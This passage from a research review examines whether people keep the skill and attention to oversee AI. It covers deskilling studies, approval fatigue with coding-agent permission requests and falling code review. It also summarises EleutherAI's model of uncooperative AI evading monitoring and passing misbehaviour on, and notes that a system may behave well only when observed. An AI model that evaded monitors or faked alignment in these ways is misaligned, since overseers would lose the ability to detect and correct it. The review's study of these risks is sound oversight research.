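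The best evidence would come from studies that follow people over months of AI use, compare them with similar people who work without it, and test how well both groups find faults unaided. Lists of possible harms are much weaker evidence. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 21.3% of the risk scenarios for AI agents at work involve eroding people's abilities, and 97% of those arise where AI assists a worker instead of replacing one. These figures count scenarios, so they suggest where to look for skill loss but don't measure how often it happens. The paper also rates 79% of these risks as "limited" in severity. If the real losses are small, or a short refresher course reverses them, premise 3 gives little reason for alarm.

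People may also learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The same speed also means that findings about last year's tools may not apply to this year's.

### Premise 4: whether organisations will maintain it

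Research topics are one sign of what developers do unprompted. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for words connected with different risks in the documentation of seven series of AI models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and in the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine learning and language technology conferences from 2022 to 2025. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten of the 18,000 concerned threats to users' cognitive or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling.

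The search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the count could have missed a paper about "automation bias" or "loss of expertise". Chalkidis and Søgaard checked the matches in company documents by hand, but the conferences had too many papers for them to do the same. Their main sample also left out specialist conferences on human-computer interaction, where research on these questions often appears. The survey is therefore good evidence of neglect in mainstream AI research, but not in research as a whole. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, including commercial incentives and the difficulty of observing gradual harm, but say the list relies heavily on their own perception.

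The research group EleutherAI approaches the problem with a mathematical model of whether people can keep control as AI does more of the work of building AI. It divides that AI labour into a cooperative share and an uncooperative share, *q*ᵤ. Uncooperative work is work that better audits would later flag as misbehaviour and that tends to pass the same behaviour on to new systems. Cooperative work also produces some of it by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. The share of misbehaviour within reach of the monitors is

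*O* = *m* / (*m* + *e*)

where *m* is the accumulated stock of methods for detecting and fixing misbehaviour and *e* is the stock of ways in which it escapes notice. *e* grows as systems become more complex and as uncooperative systems find ways to evade monitoring.

On EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share, *q*ᵤ, starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Monitoring roughly three times as much, or fixing known problems six times as fast, would keep the share below 10%. EleutherAI concludes that current investment in safety is much too low. That supports premise 4 to the extent that current spending shows what companies do when left alone. But the inputs are very uncertain. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is passed on, the share settles at about 1.5%.

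The model doesn't test premise 3, because it holds human labour fixed and leaves out skill loss. In the model, making people better at monitoring doesn't change the long-run result, because the human share of the work shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. This seems to count against protecting human capacity, but it depends on letting cooperative AI take over the monitoring. The model doesn't cover how anyone would know that the AI is cooperative, which is the question behind premise 2. EleutherAI's simulations give a reason to keep asking that question, because for every good path there is a bad one on which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of its level on the good path.

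Company budgets and staff schedules would provide more direct evidence on premise 4. If many firms already paid for unaided practice and tested their reviewers without any law or customer requiring it, the premise would be wrong. Whether firms do this voluntarily depends largely on whether the market rewards careful checking.

### Premise 5: what protection would cost

Practising without AI takes time that people could spend working faster with it. Suppose AI makes an engineer four times as productive. In 20 days with AI, the engineer does as much as in 80 days without it. Working one of the 20 days unaided reduces that to 77 days' worth of work, a loss of just under 4%. However much AI speeds up the work, the loss can't exceed 5%. That looks small, but nobody can judge whether it is worthwhile without knowing whether one day in 20 is enough to preserve the skill.

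In other settings, the harm falls on third parties. If a radiologist reads scans unaided to stay in practice, a patient may go home with a tumour that the software would have found. The hospital can reduce this risk by using old scans with known diagnoses, or by having the radiologist read each new scan before running the software. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) discusses the related worry that explicit controls on AI will block harmless actions and require unnecessary human intervention. Slower medical research or more expensive legal help also harms people, even if no incident report records it.

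The objection is a good reason not to protect every skill that AI makes less necessary. An insurer needs some people who can decide a claim unaided, but it probably doesn't need anyone who can add up the payments by hand, since a cheap independent calculator can check the totals. Premise 5 would be secure if scores on a fault-finding test predicted who catches real faults, a known amount of practice kept those scores up, and the testing and practice cost less than the harm they prevented.

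### If alignment succeeds

Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. If alignment succeeded, the systems would understand what people want, report their own mistakes, ask when they are unsure and find faults sooner than any auditor could. Human checks would then mostly add delay and new errors. In the terms used earlier, the demand for oversight would fall until there was no gap left to close, and there would be no reason to keep paying people to stay ready.

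Much of this may turn out to be right, but someone has to establish that alignment has succeeded before it is safe to relax oversight. A system that shares people's goals and one that merely behaves well under observation could have the same record for a long time. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, applies the duty not to undermine human oversight "during the current phase of development". Someone will have to judge when that phase is over, and if people have lost the capacity to oversee AI by then, they will have to rely on the AI systems to make that judgment. This seems the best reply to the objection, though it justifies protecting the capacity only until there is reliable evidence of alignment.

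Großmann gives broader replies. He argues that human values conflict and change, so "aligned" has no fixed meaning, and that no general procedure can certify a complex system in every situation. He accepts that approximate alignment may be good enough for many uses. His strongest point is that well-behaved parts can still form a harmful whole. In a study he cites, a predictive policing program sends officers to an area, they record more crime there because they are present, and the program uses those records to send more officers. As with the agent that kept turning students away, no single decision has to look wrong, so this point supports keeping people who study the whole system more than people who review single outputs.

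*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that even an aligned system, one that faithfully pursues its users' goals, will do harm if those goals are malicious or thoughtless. Skilled overseers inside the users' organisation may not help, since they answer to the people who set those goals. This danger calls for capable overseers outside the organisation, such as independent auditors and public officials.

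*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that permanent human control over very advanced AI is untenable, and that attempting it could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. This objection concerns how much authority people should keep, but even people who wanted to give an AI system more independence would need to understand it well enough to decide whether to trust it.

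### Self-government as a separate reason

The five premises make an instrumental case: human capacity matters because it prevents harm. If AI could reliably prevent more harm without human overseers, that case would no longer hold. Some philosophers would still object to removing them, because they think it matters in itself that people govern their own affairs.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the republican theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same theory to AI. A perfectly kind AI ruler would still dominate its citizens if they had no effective means to contest its decisions, and knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them.

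Rost thinks the best argument for AI rule is that it might produce better outcomes, but replies that citizens would need an independent way to tell whether it had. Legislators can check a central bank because they have their own economists, can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the bank's leaders. If an AI ruler were far more capable than any human institution, citizens might depend on it even to know whether they were measuring the right things. Rost assumes that the ruler is trying to fulfil its mandate, so the problem would remain even if alignment had largely succeeded.

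This reply brings back the instrumental concern about detecting failure, but the objection to domination doesn't depend on that concern. The two arguments are also reasons to protect different abilities. Preventing harm may require a radiologist who can find a tumour unaided, while self-government requires citizens and representatives who can understand, dispute and reverse public decisions. A country could keep the first ability and lose the second, for example if it had excellent radiologists but its parliament approved whatever its software recommended.

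### Whose target it could be

Developers could aim to build AI that doesn't weaken its overseers. They could have people use a system for several weeks, then test how many faults they find without it, and treat a decline as a defect in the product. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose assistants that sometimes ask users to reflect instead of answering at once. When they gave DeepSeek V3.2 a simple instruction to do this on three example requests, it asked more questions, but they didn't test whether users learned or remembered more. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to compare users' approvals with independent measures of oversight quality before relying on those approvals in training. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so a developer may have to accept lower satisfaction scores.

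Employers control things that developers don't, including workloads and who checks the system's output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is present but lacks real capacity. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need, and whether the organisation protects them when they disagree. An employer could set a minimum for each and stop using a system for important decisions when its reviewers fall below any of these minimums. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should oversee a system if they benefit from having its output approved.

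Governments could require developers and employers to meet such targets, which would also keep careful firms from losing business to careless ones. The World Economic Forum article argues that the rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system and regular practice working without it. Officials would need enough expertise of their own to judge the results. According to the article, the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

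## Whether people who rely on AI keep the skill to check it

The case for protecting oversight capacity rests partly on the claim that people lose, or never gain, the ability to judge a task once AI does it for them. Studies of this claim cover people with a skill to lose, such as a doctor who has examined bowels for 28 years, as well as people who have yet to gain one, such as a programmer using a code library for the first time.

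### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) sets out three terms that medical educators use. *Deskilling* is losing a skill through disuse. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill that training should have developed. *Mis-skilling* is acquiring a flawed skill in a way that looks like real learning, as when a trainee accepts the AI's errors as true.

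A radiologist who rarely reads scans without AI may become deskilled. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, who had a flawless AI-written patient note but struggled to explain its reasoning. If the resident never learned to reason through such a case, that is never-skilling. Mis-skilling could occur if screening software ignored flat, pale growths. A trainee who learned alongside it might come to see such growths as normal tissue, and would then agree with the software when it missed them.

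In an experiment that Tsim and colleagues cite, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. The experiment shows that AI can mislead students, but it is only weak evidence of mis-skilling, because they may soon forget a false explanation.

Deskilling should be the easiest of the three to repair through later practice, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Repairing never-skilling takes the full original training and a teacher who has the skill, and such teachers will become scarce if a whole generation skips the training. Practice alone can make mis-skilling worse, because the trainee repeats the error. The trainee needs cases with known answers or an expert who points out the mistake. Tsim and colleagues therefore recommend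 moving these learners from AI help to expert help.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

People can lose the ability to produce work and still be able to judge it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, divide programming skill into writing code, reading it, debugging it (finding out why it fails) and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect the details of writing code to matter less as AI tools spread, because an overseer relies mainly on the other three skills. An engineer who forgets the exact form of a command can look it up, but one who doesn't know that crashed test runs should count as failures won't look that up, because nothing in the code shows that there is anything to check.

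A programmer who has become slow at writing code may still review it well. In medical imaging, doing the task and checking the result are much harder to separate, because a doctor can find what the software missed only by doing the original search. Doctors who get worse at detection without the software therefore also get worse at catching what it misses.

It is less clear whether people can learn to judge work they have never produced. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can.

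### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers with more than a year's experience of Python and had them teach themselves Trio, a Python library that lets a program run several operations at once. The participants had 35 minutes to write two small programs. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and everyone could search the web. Then, without AI, they all took a quiz on concepts, code reading and debugging.

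The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster. Everyone with AI finished the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so the unaided group learned more despite completing less of the work. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since the typical unaided participant had to resolve three errors and the typical AI user ran into only one.

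Results within the AI group varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
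| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or verify the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener or more able. Still, the people who had the AI do the checking scored lowest, and that is a common way to handle code one doesn't understand.

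The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so it measured never-skilling on a very small scale. It can't show what happens to a programmer over five years, or to a skill the programmer already had. The participants also had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Nobody had to find a hidden fault in an AI agent's work, though the debugging questions came fairly close. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they plausibly expect them to have a larger effect than the chat assistant, because agents require even less of the user.

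*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials with 1,222 people in total. In the second, participants worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and then tried three more without it. The AI group got 71% of the final problems right and the control group 77%. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification scored 76%.

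The trial is good evidence that AI can displace practice, but weaker evidence that it destroys a skill. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have made people lose arithmetic they learned at school. The control group had just solved 11 similar problems by themselves, so they were probably better warmed up. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some of the AI group may have stopped trying.

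Field evidence covers longer periods. *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (Belshaw, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice but worse in the later exam than students who had never had it. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years, which found that after the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily answer and later remembered less in supervised tests. Much else changed in education over those ten years, so this analysis is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be.

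At least one study found no such loss of skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned programming with an AI code generator did as well without it as other beginners. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had also modified code by hand during the training, which may have given them the practice that Shen and Tamkin's heaviest AI users missed.

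*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled trials can measure whether people learn, but not at the scale at which they use AI. Companies' usage data cover that scale, but they record how people use skills they already have. Neither source can yet show whether people who start work in 2026 will be competent reviewers in 2036.

### Experienced doctors and detection software

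The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

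Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou warns that the statistical adjustments may not have fully corrected for this. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which makes the drop harder to attribute to the change in patients. But the study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking. The AI researcher Venet Osmani points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies also rose from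 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves wrote of "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes moved less across the image when detection software was running. An endoscopist who kept this habit when working without the software would miss adenomas while still knowing what they look like. If that is the cause, a reminder to search the whole image might help more than a course on recognising adenomas.

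*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI detection software. It measured how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before.

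This result offers only limited reassurance. For the experienced group, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors still used the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of knowledge.

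The longest follow-up, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), tracked one Japanese centre for three years after it installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. Detection without the software did not decline across 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same. The study involved 53 endoscopists, according to an author commentary (2026). The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Three years of ordinary experience could also have hidden a small loss of skill, and the study excluded examinations by novices.

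In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open. That seems fair, especially given the Norwegian and Japanese results. Patients at a clinic that always runs the software may also gain overall, even if its doctors' unaided detection falls. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. The loss of unaided skill would matter when the software was unavailable, and for the growths it tends to miss.

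### Essays and "cognitive debt"

The best-known study in this area is a weak guide to oversight. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without either, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE*, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. In a last session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and still seemed less engaged. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session, and some were switching the other way, from unaided writing to ChatGPT.

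Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that the original study needed about 159 participants. They also criticise its analysis of the brain recordings and its reporting of results, and recommend a more conservative reading.

Even a perfect recording of brain activity wouldn't establish that people write worse after using ChatGPT. Someone who lets it draft a paragraph has less to do at that moment, so lower brain activity is unsurprising. The finding about recall is more relevant, because people who can't remember what their own document says will find it hard to correct, though this concerns their knowledge of one text rather than their general ability.

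Some software researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own system, a sense that fits oversight better. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* attributes this usage to Storey. Every engineer on the team could still be an excellent programmer, but they would need time to study their own code, because general programming practice would not teach them how it works.

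### Calculators, search engines and agents

People have given up many skills to machines without obvious harm. Belshaw asks whether someone who stops doing long division after buying a calculator has lost anything, and argues that some skills are not worth keeping. On this view, the useful questions are whether a skill still has value and who gets to decide. People may adapt to AI by dropping skills they no longer need and getting better at directing the machine.

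The calculator is a good precedent for tasks that a machine does almost perfectly, but a poor one for work in which the machine still makes mistakes that only a knowledgeable person would notice. A calculator also leaves its user to decide what to calculate. A shopkeeper who can't do long division but knows roughly what the total should be will still notice a typing mistake.

Search engines left people with even more of the work. A programmer who found an example online had to fit it into the program, run it and fix whatever broke. Mitchell and colleagues reply to the comparison with search engines by saying that an agent acts, while a search engine only returns results. That difference therefore matters for learning as well as for risk. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports this, because the group that learned more had web search throughout. Older tools that do part of the job can leave people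 enough practice to learn from, but an agent that does the whole job may not.

Some people adapt well. The participants who asked the assistant only about concepts finished in about the same time as the AI group's average and scored much higher than those who handed over the work. Others might discover this approach over months of use. But people adapt by noticing their mistakes, and overseers often don't hear about the faults they miss. They may also misjudge their own ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students, at least 95% of whom overestimated their performance with simulated patients. Experience protects people only partly, since Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when experienced developers use an agent to write in a programming language they don't know well.

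### How aviation keeps pilots in practice

Airlines faced this problem long before AI companies did. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft from trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, for example when the workload was low. Airlines could decide how far to follow this advice.

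Binding rules cover the rarer situations. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand in slow flight, with unreliable airspeed readings and when recovering from a full stall. The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced the last two. Airline pilots must also have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Pilots thus get ordinary practice when a mistake is easy to correct, and use simulators to practice emergencies that nobody would stage in a real aircraft.

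A small experiment suggests which skills most need practice without automation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The experiment tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. If the same pattern holds for programmers, time without AI is better spent on tracing why a program gives a wrong result than on typing code from memory.

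Aviation also shows the risk of setting rules without measuring their effects. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no adequate process for assessing how well pilots could monitor automation or fly by hand. The fall in accidents over the decades does not prove that manual practice works, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over that time.

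### Evidence for the remedies

The simplest remedy is regular work without AI. The Japanese colonoscopy study offers some support, since the centre had software in only half of its rooms and unaided detection did not decline over three years. But the Polish doctors also worked without AI in nearly half of their later examinations (648 of 1,382), and their detection rate still fell. Unaided work may do little if people bring their assisted habits to it. A supervisor could check for this by recording how each doctor searches, or by having a colleague examine the same patient images. None of these studies varied the amount of unaided work, so an employer would have to test whether one day a week is enough.

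Simulator-style practice can give people cases with known answers, which ordinary work often lacks. A software company could keep a collection of past faults and have engineers look for them without AI, and a hospital could do the same with old scans. This should help with mis-skilling in particular, because the trainee finds out at once when the AI's answer was wrong. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 80 teams in realistic patient simulations, in which students were generally more confident than accurate. Team discussion narrowed the gap, and a tool that made students rate their confidence improved their reasoning. It is still unknown whether such exercises help people catch an AI system's faults months later.

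Protected junior roles are jobs in which beginners do some of the work themselves before they see the AI's answer. The main argument for them is that expertise takes a lot of practice. Pedersen and colleagues cite research finding that trainees need to perform 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to detect adenomas adequately. Employers have an obvious incentive to give those first few hundred cases to AI, or to stop hiring beginners.

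Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving polyp-detection software to trainees first, because trainees found more polyps with it. But the improvement largely disappeared when the software was turned off, so the trainees had not learned to find the extra polyps themselves. A hospital that followed the recommendation would help today's patients but might train doctors who are less able to check the software. It could avoid part of the problem by having trainees inspect each section of bowel unaided and then switch the software on for a second look, though examinations would take longer. No trial cited here has compared the two ways of training.

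AI that teaches as well as answers has the best experimental support. In the Turkish school experiment, a version of GPT-4 that tutored students instead of giving them solutions avoided most of the harm to exam results. The results for people who asked Liu and colleagues' assistant for hints, or Shen and Tamkin's for explanations, also support this, although those people chose their own approach. An AI tutor can also pass on its errors, as happened with the medical students who were given misleading explanations, so students still need some cases with answers from another source. Many people also won't choose to learn when an answer is available. When Liu and colleagues let participants use the assistant however they liked, most asked it for the answers.

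## Whether overseers notice errors

Even an overseer with the necessary skill can approve an obvious fault. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, which by default used to ask for permission before running commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The other 910 approved it, though the command never ran.

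Most of them could presumably have spotted the dangerous command if someone had told them to look for one, so training on such commands would not have helped much. They had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automatic check.

### Vigilance, rarity and anchoring

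Bainbridge's point that people can't watch a process for long when little happens applies here too. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even early in a session they missed about five out of six, so tiredness explains only part of the problem.

Faults are also hard to notice because they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled items while the researchers varied how many were targets. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. The participants were labelling data rather than reviewing an AI system's work, but someone who reviews a good AI system has a worse version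 of the same problem, since far fewer than one output in ten may be faulty.

Adding reviewers usually reduced misses, but not in that experiment's 10% condition. When most individuals miss a target, a majority vote misses it too. If three reviewers each independently miss 55% of faults, their majority misses about 57%. Letting any one objection stop the change would cut this to 17% (0.55³) but cause more false alarms.

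People tend to be drawn toward an answer they have already seen, which is called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. A fluent answer probably makes anchoring worse, because it gives the reviewer reasons to think it is right. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 51% of whom found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

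People can also rely on AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Telling those radiologists to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have made their results worse.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue combines several of these problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the agent's frequent requests cause it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which is weak evidence of fatigue by itself because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. That difference is stronger evidence, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

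Agents' requests for permission often give users too little information to make a sensible decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved an uninformative request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. Users who get many requests like this might understandably switch them off.

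Developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful with permissions. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is a gap in oversight because an agent can send a password to an outside server without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

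Hearing about problems didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. All of these data are self-reported, and people may misjudge their own habits.

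*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust. A developer who takes a record of quick approvals as evidence of what users want would then give the agent more freedom, even though users may not want that.

### Physicians with a failing AI

In the cases so far, the AI stayed the same while the person's attention declined. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports a trial in which the AI got worse instead. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, according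 to Neely (2026) in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by rejecting its answer, which they did in more than half of the cases. Yet only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. It seems that a person can repeatedly disagree with a system without concluding that it has broken down, perhaps by attributing each disagreement to a hard case.

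Misplaced trust may not explain the whole fall in accuracy, because the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block, which may have made the task itself harder. Neely adds that the trial tested a single skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. A slower decline would do less harm at first but would probably be even harder to notice, so the trial could overstate or understate the problem.

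### More output than anyone can read

The physicians looked at every case, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where people could no longer do that. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

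By the end, the company was making 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, about 11 had no human review, while by the end it was making about 310, of which about 99 had none.

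| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed still grew about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of this gap, and the share of changes they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

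Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects and gradual damage to the code. Developers also revert only the faults they notice. The study covers one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so results may differ elsewhere.

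Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same strain in the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, as they had in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally. Human review fell most among accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter through automation, from about 50% to below 30%. Part of that drop came from a change in which projects were active, since the rate in projects active throughout was about 40%.

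Fewer comments per line do not necessarily mean worse review. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in 2026 than in 2024. With that much more code and the same number of comments, comments per line would have fallen by 65%. The observed falls are close to that or smaller. This comparison is rough, because the code figure is a median for regular contributors while the comment rate covers all changes, but it suggests that reviewers may have kept up their effort as the amount of code grew.

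There are other innocent explanations. AI tools write long tests and routine code that need little discussion. Automatic checks may already have raised the points people used to raise, and an author may have spent an hour correcting the agent before anyone else saw the change. A reviewer can also read every line and find nothing wrong. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Bodkin and colleagues accept that understanding may be good when the figures fall and poor when they hold steady. They would use the figures to decide where an auditor should start asking questions.

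### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Counts of comments can't show what a reviewer was looking for. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports observations of a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks. It describes three kinds of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent as it runs, and steering it through instructions and limits set beforehand.

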